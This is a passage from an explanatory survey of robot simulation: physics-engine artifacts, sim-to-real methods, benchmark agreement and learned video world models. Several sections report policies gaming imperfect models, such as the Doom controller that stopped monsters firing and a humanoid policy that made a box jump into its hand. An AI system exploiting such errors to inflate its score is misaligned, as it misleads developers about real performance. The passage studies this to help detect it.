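MuJoCo's artifacts were rare and slow, but it can report false contacts too. In one LIBERO trial, it reported that a mug had penetrated part of a microwave by 243 millimetres, while its own distance function gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug left the gripper at 1.6 metres per second.

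The detector was also much less reliable outside RoboTwin. One of the researchers watched 400 trials and found a real artifact in only 26% of those flagged in RoboLab and 30% of those flagged in RoboDojo. Many of the false alarms in RoboLab came from a shelf rack sliding on a table. The detector missed few artifacts, since only 1 of 200 unflagged trials contained one. In RoboDojo, the depth of the reported contact helped to separate real artifacts from false alarms. Of the 38 deep contacts, 24 were real artifacts, compared with only 8 of the 62 shallower than 3 millimetres.

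Simple alarms did somewhat worse in RoboLab when the researchers set them to flag the same share of trials:

| Method | Flagged trials with a real artifact | Real artifacts found |
|---|---|---|
| SimuGuard | 26% | 84% |
| Highest speed | 20% | 65% |
| Largest change of velocity in one step | 19% | 62% |
| Deepest overlap | 13% | 34% |

The speed alarm did about as well as SimuGuard overall when its threshold was tuned on the human judgments. A team willing to label some trials by hand could therefore start with the speed alarm, which is much easier to build. The team would still need exact replays to find the cause.

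The false contacts in RoboDojo and some of those in RoboLab look like the ones in RoboTwin, but they arise in PhysX's GPU code. The threshold doesn't contribute to the false contacts in RoboDojo, and the researchers haven't found their cause.

### Objects that start inside the table or stick to the gripper

The audit also showed why LIBERO's faulty starting states hardly affect the score. The objects start up to 38 millimetres deep in the floor or the table. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.8 metres per second, and in the example from Zhou and colleagues, they land within 0.3 seconds. The policy first acts after 0.75 seconds, when everything is at rest again. A policy that started immediately would face moving objects. The depth is the same in every state of a given scene, so the cause is probably one wrong height per scene. Listing all overlaps before the first physics step would have revealed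 the error.

In RoboLab, the review of unflagged trials found a different fault, in which a remote control stayed attached to a gripper that had already opened. SimuGuard's detector can't catch this because an object stuck to the gripper moves no faster than the robot. The researchers added a rule that flags a trial if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers, and it moves at least 10 centimetres with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 trials. The researchers checked 20 of those, and in 10 the object had stuck to the gripper or passed through it.

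Leaving out all 179 trials raises π0.5's score from 28.1% to 29.2%, so the fault mostly hurt the policies, which couldn't put the object down. The researchers haven't found its cause. In training, the same fault could instead help a policy, which might learn to carry objects on an open hand.

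## Matching the simulator to the real robot

Even in a simulator without bugs, a robot can move differently from the real one, because many of the masses, friction values and motor settings in its description are guesses. Developers can measure these values, train the policy on many different values, or use recordings of the real robot to correct the simulator's output.

### System identification

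System identification searches for the parameter values with which the simulator best reproduces a recorded motion. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, do this with legged robots that hang in the air. For 20 to 60 seconds, they send all the joints target angles that swing back and forth at a rising frequency. The simulator then replays the same targets, and the error of a parameter list p is

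ℓ(p) = (1/k) Σ ‖q_real − q_sim(p)‖²

where q_real and q_sim are the measured and simulated joint angles at k moments. For each joint, p contains the inertia, the damping, the dry friction and a constant offset in the angle. One delay applies to the whole robot, so a robot with 12 joints has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES searches for the best list:

1. Draw 4,096 candidate lists at random around a current best guess, one for each parallel copy of the robot.
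2. Replay the recorded commands in every copy and compute the error.
3. Move the guess towards the candidates with the smallest errors, and adjust how widely the next candidates scatter in each direction.
4. Repeat until the error stops falling.

Such a fit can't determine every value. Doubling the inertias, friction terms and controller gains together would leave the motion unchanged, so the developer has to know the gains in advance. The hanging robot also doesn't touch the ground, so the recording contains no information about the ground.

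On the four-legged robot ANYmal, the resulting policy used 32% less energy over the same distance than policies from earlier methods. Bjelonic and colleagues also trained it with a new reward for saving energy, so identification alone doesn't explain the improvement. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a cleaner comparison for grasping. With less than four minutes of real data, eight of ten policies trained in the best-matching model succeeded at the grasp on the real robot, and none trained in the worst-matching model did.

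### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation draws new parameter values for each simulated trial or copy and looks for the policy with the highest average return:

maximise over π:  E[ J(π, ξ) ],  with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here ξ is one set of values, such as a mass, a friction coefficient and a delay, and p(ξ) describes the range. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) follows ordinary practice for a four-legged robot, using 4,096 simulated copies whose foot friction, bounciness and body mass vary by 5 to 20%. The policy transferred well to the real robot only after the developers added a motor model learned from data.

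Randomisation makes the policy tolerate the sim-to-real gap, ideally because the randomised range includes the real robot's values. It doesn't close the gap, as *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) points out. A policy with memory can also estimate those values from its recent motion. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) is a common way to do this.

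### Learned corrections

A learned correction keeps the engine and adds a neural network that makes up for its errors. In *ASAP* (2025), the network changes the action before the simulator receives it:

s_next = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a))

where s is the robot's state, a the action and Δ the correction. The researchers first run a simulator-trained policy on the real robot and record what happens. They then start the simulator from the recorded states and train Δ so that the simulated robot ends each step where the real one did. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, Δ learns to weaken the leg commands, and the simulated robot fails at the same jumps. Finally, they retrain the policy in the corrected simulator and run it on the robot without Δ, since the real robot needs no correction.

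On a Unitree G1 humanoid, this reduced the average position error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a motion that was not in the recordings. Two robots broke during data collection, and the researchers settled for correcting only the four ankle joints, which took 100 recorded clips. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400.

### A foot on a floor of unknown friction

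Suppose a robot brakes from 2 metres per second by pushing one foot against the floor. The policy chooses u, the horizontal push as a fraction of the normal force. If u is no larger than the friction coefficient μ, the foot holds and the reward is u. Otherwise the foot slips and the reward is zero. The real floor has a μ of 0.8, but the developer knows only that μ lies between 0.4 and 1.0, with every value equally likely.

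With randomisation, a push of u holds on a fraction (1 − u)/0.6 of the simulated floors, so the average reward is

u (1 − u) / 0.6

This is highest at u = 0.5, where the foot slips on one floor in six. Training leads to this push despite the slips because the stronger braking on the other floors more than makes up for them. If the developer subtracts at least 0.2 points per slip, the best push falls to 0.4, and the foot never slips.

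Suppose the real floor's friction coefficient is 0.8. System identification finds this value if the recording contains slips that reveal it. But if the robot's horizontal force on the floor never exceeded 0.3 times the normal force, every coefficient above 0.3 fits the recording equally well. The search may then return 1.0, and a policy that relies on the extra friction will slip on the real floor. A learned correction has the same problem because the recording contains no slips to learn from.

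| Approach | Push u | On the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| Identification or correction, with slips in the data | 0.8 | Stops in 25 cm |
| Identification or correction, without slips in the data | Up to 1.0 | May slip |
| Randomisation | 0.5 | Stops in 41 cm |
| Randomisation with a penalty for slipping | 0.4 | Stops in 51 cm |

The policy in the top row has no margin for lower friction. If spilled water reduces μ to 0.6, the robot slips under that policy but still stops under both randomised policies.

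The choice of recorded motions therefore matters a great deal. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) selects commands that reveal as much as possible about the unknown values. It reports that tracking on a four-legged robot and a humanoid was better than with randomisation.

### The approaches compared on a walking robot

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on TRON 1, a 19-kilogram two-legged robot with point feet. The robot had to walk with a 15-kilogram load or on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Both conditions were outside the narrow randomisation range (friction from 0.4 to 1.2, loads up to 3 kilograms) but within the wide one (friction from 0.05 to 1.5, loads up to 20 kilograms). The paper's own method trains a neural network to predict the robot's motion,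 first on simulated data and then on real data, and retrains the policy using that network as the simulator.

For most of the comparison, MuJoCo stood in for reality, and the policies came from Isaac Sim. The table gives the share of ten-second stretches without a failure:

| Method | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomisation with memory (RMA) | 70% | 95% |
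| System identification | 96% | 0% |
| Learned motion model | 97% | 99% |

Wide randomisation scored zero because the robot sank into a deep crouch and walked on its knees. It stayed stable, but Dai and colleagues required upright walking and counted this as a failure.

Identification failed on the slippery floor because it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 instead of 0.25. The fit could adjust only this coefficient and the added mass, so their values may have compensated for other differences between the two engines. The learned model used the same recordings but was far less constrained in what it could adjust.

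The researchers tested only the policy with narrow randomisation and their own on the physical robot, so the real tests don't show whether RMA would have done as well. With about 30 minutes of real data per condition, the number of successful trials rose from 0 to 4 of 5 with the load and from 0 to 5 of 5 on an oiled sheet.

The ranking of the methods also depends on what is wrong with the simulator. *ASAP* reports a test in which the Genesis simulator took the place of the real world. On the hardest humanoid motions, the error was 175 millimetres without any adjustment, 186 with identified parameters and 129 with the learned correction. Identification made the result slightly worse, probably because no setting of the chosen parameters could reproduce Genesis.

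### Engines against recorded impacts

To find out how well engines reproduce real contact, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, used 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They fitted friction, stiffness and damping separately for each engine and compared the simulated paths with the real ones:

| Engine | Average position error | Average rotation error | Fitted friction |
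|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The errors are modest for a tumbling cube. The largest ones came from tosses in which the real cube bounced and settled on another face while the simulated one slid. (These are the engines of 2021, when Drake still used a different contact solver.)

The researchers measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the table until the cube slid. The fitted values in the last column range from about half to twice that, although the cube and table were the same throughout. Each fitted value partly compensates for errors in the engine's contact model, so it may not carry over to another engine or even to another kind of motion.

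Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings of the two-legged robot Cassie after a jump. Drake and MuJoCo both predicted the vertical motion of the pelvis well during the first 50 milliseconds of contact. When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, both simulators overestimated the twist that followed, perhaps because a single contact point can't resist twisting. The feet didn't slip, so changing the friction coefficient hardly affected the error, as in the braking example. Stiffness and damping could also vary widely without much loss of accuracy, and the researchers conclude that developers don't need to identify contact parameters extensively.

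That conclusion doesn't hold for every material. In the GAUGE tests, Wang and colleagues also simulated cloth and foam. For slowly stretched satin, the errors of Isaac Sim and Newton were smaller than the variation between real trials. When the satin swung quickly, Isaac Sim's error was 128 times that variation and Genesis's was about nine times. For soft foam, every engine's error was at least ten times the variation.

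### CLASH: correcting only the collisions

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, replace just the part of the simulator that handles collisions between two objects. In their experiments, a robot arm strikes a small block on a table. A network f receives the state before the collision and a list P of friction and damping values, and predicts the state afterwards:

S_post = f(S_pre, P)

Training has three stages:

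1. The network learns from 100,000 collisions in MuJoCo with random speeds, impact points and values of P. It now imitates MuJoCo, errors included.
2. The researchers record 10 real collisions. They keep the network fixed and adjust P until the predictions match as well as possible, which is ordinary system identification.
3. They keep P fixed and train the network for just ten more steps on the same 10 collisions. Stopping early keeps it from memorising them.

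The finished simulator calls the network when it detects a collision and leaves everything else to MuJoCo.

The researchers tested the predictions on 100 further collisions in each setting and counted those with a relative error below 10%. For a half-cylinder, 76% of the method's predictions met this threshold, compared with 64% for MuJoCo with fitted parameters and 42% for a network trained only on the 10 real collisions. For square and triangular blocks, the method beat MuJoCo by only five percentage points.

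They then trained policies to push the half-cylinder along three routes with repeated strikes, and tested each policy ten times per route on a real arm:

| Route | Trained in MuJoCo | Trained with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Middle | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Hardest | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Across all three routes, successes rose from 7 to 18 out of 30 trials. Chance variation between trials would rarely produce a gap this large, but another training run could give a different result.

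When the task was to send a block to a chosen position with a single strike, the average miss fell by 26 to 35%, for instance from 2.5 to 1.6 centimetres for the half-cylinder. The search for the right strike also took a little over half as long, because the network is faster than MuJoCo's collision calculation. But the square block still ended up an average of 71 degrees from its target orientation, almost as much as without the correction, and the triangle did slightly worse than before. MuJoCo miscalculates how a block's spin decays on the table, and the network doesn't affect how the block slides after the impact. The method also needs a new network for every pair of shapes.

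### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

For robot arms, much recent work measures whether a policy's simulated score predicts its real one. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 combinations of robot and task before and after system identification, with scores from 0 to 1. The average difference between simulated and real scores fell from 0.055 to 0.044. The difference shrank for eight combinations, grew for one and stayed the same for five. The gain is small partly because the scores already agreed well.

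The final correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.97 over 22 combinations. All the newly tested policies had the same design, with separate training for each task, so this figure mostly shows that the simulator distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones. It is weaker evidence that the simulator can identify the better of two policies.

Other studies compare policies, and they find that the order often carries over while the success rates don't:

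- In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One cause was a description error: the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot pushed it away more easily.
- In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low, but the three types of policy kept their order.
- In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that stacked real dishes in 100% of trials succeeded in only 34% of simulated ones. The order of the three policies on this task was still right.
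- *MANIGUARD* (2026) finds that simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is.

Simulated and real results agree less on tasks that require precision. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for general tasks and 0.74 once it includes three precise ones. A single wrong rule in the simulator can lower the correlation even more. In Habitat, letting robots slide along walls reduced it from 0.84 to 0.18.

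Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, published one ranking from 42 simulated tasks and another from 18 real ones, all for robots with two arms. Ten policies appear in both. The scores run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partly finished tasks:

| Policy | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.4 | 22.9 |
| X-VLA | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.4 | 4.1 |
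| GalaxeaVLA | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| π0 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| DM0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.70, but it drops to 0.47 without π0.5, which ranks first in both. InternVLA-A1 ranks eighth in simulation and second in reality. Chen and colleagues warn that the simulated and real tasks are not matched pairs, so the differences come partly from the tasks. The choice of robot doesn't seem to explain them, because the simulation uses only the ARX X5, and restricting the real scores to that robot lowers the correlation to 0.63.

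Chance also plays a part. Three of the ten policies finished only 3 of their 180 real trials. The false contacts in RoboDojo's simulation are an unlikely cause, because correcting for them did not change the ranking of the eight policies that Zhou and colleagues checked. A developer could use such a simulation to discard the weakest policies, but not to choose between X-VLA and InternVLA-A1.

### Wrong values and wrong models

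Randomisation covers errors in a model's parameter values but not in its form. Varying the friction coefficient changes the width of a friction pyramid but not its shape. If the pyramid's square cross-section surrounds the true disc, the foot in the braking example can push √2 times too hard along a diagonal on every simulated floor. A policy that learns to brake along the diagonal will choose u = 0.71 instead of 0.5. It still slips on one floor in six in simulation, but it slips on about half of real floors with the same range of coefficients. With a heavy penalty for slipping, the policy chooses 0.57 and never slips in simulation, but it slips on 28% of the real floors.

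Fitting the friction coefficient to recorded data doesn't remove the error of the pyramid approximation. If the recording contains only diagonal pushes on a floor with μ = 0.8, the best-fit coefficient is 0.57, and the simulated floor then grips 29% too weakly along the axes. A learned correction could represent the round friction cone if the data include pushes in many directions.

Wide variation can still make an exploit unreliable. If the robot faces a random direction in each trial and can't sense the pyramid's axes, it can't aim for the diagonal, although the simulated floor still grips 12% too well on average. Variation has an even greater effect on exploits that depend on timing. The bouncing ball that gained energy from a long time step gained far more from perfectly timed landings than from random ones. Random masses and delays would make such timing hard to learn, although the small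 average gain would remain.

A developer can also add variation that isn't tied to a particular contact model. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes training with random forces on the robot, which transfers about as well as training with randomised parameters. But random disturbances don't resemble the actual error. *ASAP* compared its learned correction with random noise added to the actions. The correction left an error of 126 millimetres, while the best random noise left 150 or 173 (the paper gives both figures). The learned corrections were largest at the knees and ankles and differed between left and right, which uniform noise can't reproduce. A developer could also train in two engines with different contact models, so that a policy would gain little from an exploit that works in only one.

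All this variation tends to make policies cautious. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes the result of randomisation as an average solution that doesn't suit any specific robot or environment. The braking robot takes up to twice the necessary distance to stop, and TRON 1 walked on its knees. Acosta and colleagues argue that randomisation works best when the ranges are small and the rest of the simulation is accurate. Bjelonic and colleagues do roughly this. They keep the identified motor values fixed and vary only what will change from place to place, such as terrain, ground friction and pushes from outside.

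## Learned models used in place of a physics engine

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next, based on past observations and the agent's action. Developers train it on recordings, such as robot videos paired with the commands the robot received. The model can then replace the physics engine in training or testing the agent. The two-legged robot TRON 1 learned to carry a heavy load in a world model that predicted the robot's motion as numbers. Most recent models for robot arms predict video.

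### A policy inside a learned model

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets out how a policy runs in such a model. The policy π receives an image o, the robot's state s and an instruction l, and chooses an action:

a_t = π(o_t, s_t, l)

The world model M then generates the next image from the earlier ones and the action. Slightly simplified, this is

o_{t+1} = M(o_1, …, o_t, a_t)

The policy receives the generated image in place of a camera image and chooses its next action. After the last frame, a person or a vision-language model judges whether the task succeeded.

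Nothing in the learned model M corresponds to a mass, a friction coefficient or a contact. If a can slips out of a gripper in a physics engine, a developer can read the friction value, list the contacts and rerun the scene with a different setting. When the same slip appears in a video generated by a learned model, its cause lies somewhere in millions or billions of network weights, and the usual remedy is to collect more recordings and train again.

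Video also has a coarse time scale. At 24 frames per second, frames are 42 milliseconds apart, which is about ten physics steps in RoboTwin. A finger closing at half a metre per second moves 2 centimetres in that time. Most impacts begin and end between two frames, so the model has to learn their results from video that doesn't show the impacts themselves.

### Monsters that stopped shooting

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. In the original game, a scene from Doom, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

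The researchers recorded 10,000 games with random actions. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the 64 numbers for the next image and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a controller, with only 1,088 parameters, that survived as long as possible in the predicted game.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that, in some games, kept the monsters from shooting at all. It could also move so that a fireball disappeared as it began to form. These moves don't work in the real game. The controller had reached situations that the random recordings hardly covered, where the predictions were wrong. The controller also received the second network's internal memory as input, which made it easier to find actions that manipulated the predictions.

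To make this harder, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness. Their model predicts a range of possible next states and draws one of them, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the draws vary. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
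| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers that looked almost perfect in the model did slightly worse in the real game than a player who acts at random, who scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller didn't need a trick to survive in the model, because the predicted monsters never fired whatever it did. At 1.15, fireballs could appear or swerve unpredictably, so the controller had to learn to dodge. The controller trained at 1.15 beat the best score then on the public leaderboard, 820.

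A developer who relied on scores inside the model would have chosen the lowest temperature, which gave the worst result in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting, and such testing is harder with a robot than with Doom.

### Exploits in newer models

Larger networks and more data haven't removed the problem. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In the learned model, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose without grasping anything, and the box jumped into the hand. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used recordings of the result to refine the model, which then no longer moved the box by itself. Lifting an empty hand is harmless, but testing an exploit that involves fast or forceful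 motion on hardware could be dangerous.

*PlayWorld* (2026) reports that several policies fine-tuned in other video models partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned a high predicted reward. Its own model learns from a robot that plays with objects autonomously, which provides more varied contacts, and policies trained in it improved on the real robot. *HaWMPO* (2026) leaves the model's errors in place and reduces the influence of the most unrealistic stretches of video on the policy, which can work only if the method recognises those stretches.

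A theoretical paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), asks whether a model could be wrong and still safe to optimise in. It calls a model exploitable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′)  but  J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

The paper proves that if policies can be any rules whatsoever, including rules that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same score. An imperfect model therefore can't avoid exploitation by giving the same score to just some of the policies that reality ranks differently. The proof also applies to physics engines, since they are imperfect models too. It shows only that a misleading pair of policies exists. It doesn't show how much the pair matters or whether training would find it.

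The paper also derives a safe horizon, a prediction length within which any reversal stays inside a chosen tolerance. Shorter predictions are safer because errors add up. If each generated frame had a 1% chance of an error that changed the outcome, about 10% of ten-frame predictions and 33% of forty-frame predictions would contain such an error.

### Worlds generated from a prompt

Some video models generate a whole environment from a written description. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) produces 720p video at 24 frames per second and responds to the user's movements in real time. It can use what it showed up to about a minute earlier, so a tree usually looks the same when the user turns back to it. The developers had SIMA, an agent for virtual worlds, pursue goals in the generated scenes. SIMA could only send navigation commands, so the test involved no grasping.

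Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google DeepMind's official page, *Genie 4*, warns that details, and even which objects exist, can change, especially in long sessions. It also describes a robotics experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions. A caption such as "close the gripper" doesn't specify how fast or how hard, so the experiment doesn't test whether the video responds correctly to motor commands.

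Two minutes would be enough for most tabletop tasks. A physics engine is safer for a robot that has to remember which drawer it put something in ten minutes ago, because the engine stores the object's position until something moves it.

### Testing robot policies in generated video

Robotics researchers mostly use smaller video models that take the robot's actual commands as input. So far, they have used these models mainly to estimate how well existing policies would do on a real robot, without the time and repeated resetting that real trials require.

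*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluates six policies on 90 matched sessions each. Its model generates a video of each session from the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judges from the video whether the task succeeded. The correlation between estimated and real success rates was 0.983, but with only six policies, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to nearly 1. The actions may also have made the estimate easier. If they come from the real sessions, they can reveal a failure, for example when the robot drops an object and reaches for it again.

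In closed-loop tests, the policy reacts to the generated images, so one wrong frame can change the rest of the test. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) still reports a correlation of 0.989 with real results. *ProWorld* (2026), whose model predicts the robot's state along with several camera views, reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks.

A high correlation with real results does not rule out a constant bias. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks in two video models, and both models made the tasks easier than they were in reality. One reason is what *ProWorld* calls an interaction hallucination, in which the gripper misses an object but the video shows the object being lifted.

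*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this effect with 240 recorded action sequences from RoboTwin. The results of the earlier models followed the line

estimated success = 0.919 × reference success + 0.087

so a policy that never succeeded would have appeared to succeed in almost 9% of trials. The researchers trained their own model further to follow the actions more faithfully, which cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The reference here is RoboTwin's own simulator, so a video model that matched it perfectly would also throw cans out of baskets.

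Speed settings can also change the result. Many video models turn random noise into an image over several sampling steps, and fewer steps make them faster. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies on 17 tasks in five models. With only two sampling steps, the models trained just to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA is better on the real robot. Two models with an internal representation that is easier to predict over time kept the right order. Reducing the sampling steps to save time therefore carries a risk similar to that of cutting a physics engine's solver iterations.

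The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a model's agreement with reality depends on which policies a study compares. A model that ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. The Doom controllers are an extreme example. A correlation of 0.98 among policies trained elsewhere is good evidence that the model can compare such policies, but weak evidence that a new policy can safely be trained in it.

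### How often generated videos break physical rules

Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, collected 761 videos of robot tasks from five video generators. Two people checked every video for five kinds of error and discussed the cases where they disagreed. The table shows the share of videos with each error:

| Generator | Object moves without contact | Object appears, vanishes or duplicates | Object passes through a solid | Robot's links bend or stretch | Rigid object changes shape |
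|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 20% | 13% | 11% | 74% | 24% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 37% | 14% | 15% | 75% | 33% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43% | 16% | 11% | 92% | 29% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 45% | 30% | 22% | 56% | 47% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 81% | 56% | 53% | 82% | 58% |

The first three are models for robotics, and the other two are general video generators. The most common error, a robot whose rigid parts bend, can't occur in an engine that treats each link as one rigid body. Objects can pass through solids in both learned models and physics engines. The generators worked from prompts, so the figures don't show whether a video would respond correctly to a particular motor command.

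Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker that tracks the objects, reconstructs their 3D positions, and shows a vision-language model the frames that may contain an error. Given one faulty and one sound video, it rates the faulty one as worse 89% of the time on average, compared with 83% for Gemini 4 Argon, which judged 16 evenly spaced frames. The choice of frames matters most when solids pass through each other, because this can last only a few frames. But the checker also flags 8 to 18% of real videos, depending on the kind of error, so a low violation rate from the checker alone is hard to interpret.

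Gravity is not among the five errors. *PVBench* (2026) covers more of mechanics, with 600 prompts and 46 measures that include conservation laws. About 30% of the prompts involve robots or other embodied agents. Gravity can be checked simply even when the scale of the video is unknown. At 24 frames per second, a falling object should move 1.7 centimetres further in each frame than in the one before. In pixels, this increase should stay constant as long as the camera is still and the object's distance from it hardly changes.

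*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) uses 3D scenes generated by a program to test whether objects continue to exist when hidden and whether solids block each other. Because the program records where every object is, the scenes can also serve as training data.

### Hybrids: an engine for the state, a network for the images

A hybrid simulator uses an engine to compute motion and a video model only to draw the images. *AgentGarten* (October 2026) works this way. At each moment, the engine updates the positions of all objects and exports a map of the visible surfaces, showing either their distance from the camera or the direction they face. A neural renderer turns this map into a realistic image, guided by a reference picture, a text description and its own earlier frames.

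The engine never reads the images. A badly drawn frame can mislead the agent into a wrong action, but it can't itself move a box or remove it from the engine's memory. A developer can also replay the same events with a different appearance or from another camera.

The renderer produces 36.5 frames per second at 480 by 832 pixels on one H100 graphics card. It draws them in blocks of 16 that take 0.44 seconds each, so an agent can respond to what it sees only about twice a second. A can that slipped from a gripper would fall almost a metre while one block is drawn.

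*AgentGarten* tested the system on hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. Both were pretrained AI agents that saw only the rendered images, acted by writing short Python programs, and kept notes between rounds of five games. Hiders built a shelter by the fourth round, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth. The agents in the 2019 study needed many millions of games to reach the same strategies. The paper acknowledges that the numbers aren't directly comparable, because the new agents already knew what walls and ramps are for.

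Realistic images don't correct errors in the underlying physics. If the engine let players surf on a crate by dragging it while standing on it, they could still do so in the realistic version. To save computation, the renderer also works with reduced maps, which can lose thin parts, narrow gaps and small changes in contact. A symmetrical object can spin without changing its map, so the renderer has to fill in how the label on a can turns.

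Driving research uses the same division of labour. The learned model OmniDreams generates the sensor images inside a simulator called AlpaSim, which handles the traffic and the physics. CLASH instead used a learned model for the collisions and a physics engine for everything else.

### Errors in contact-rich tasks

Exact replays helped researchers trace RoboTwin's flying cans to a single threshold in PhysX. A video model can also repeat an error exactly if it starts from the same random numbers, but there is no faulty line of code to find. Retraining may remove the error but introduce another. Researchers can at least partly predict where errors will occur, because errors grow with the length of the video and are more likely in situations that the recordings rarely show, such as failed grasps when most of the recordings are successful demonstrations.

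Video resolution is a serious handicap for tight fits. If an image 832 pixels wide shows one metre of a table, each pixel covers 1.2 millimetres, so a 0.1-millimetre clearance between a peg and its hole is a twelfth of a pixel. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that small errors in geometry or force can decide whether a grasp or an insertion works. A physics engine can represent such a clearance, although its contact model may still get the friction in the hole wrong.

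Video mostly doesn't show force. A hand squeezing a rigid can with 5 newtons looks the same as one squeezing with 50, so a policy can't learn a gentle grip from video alone, and a tester can't use video to check whether a robot stays under a 200-newton limit. A learned model could also predict touch readings, but only if its training recordings include them.

The case for learned models is stronger for soft materials. All three engines in the GAUGE tests simulated soft foam poorly. A video model needs no stiffness value for foam or cloth, because it learns from footage of the real material. It is not known whether one would predict the foam better, because the GAUGE tests included none of the video models above.

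For now, a physics engine is better for training policies to grip and insert rigid parts, and a video model is most useful for comparing finished policies, particularly on objects that engines simulate badly. For teams that still want to train in a video model, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* suggests first testing whether a policy can exploit the model's errors. If the policy's score rises in the model but not on the robot, the videos of its best trials will probably show where the model is wrong.
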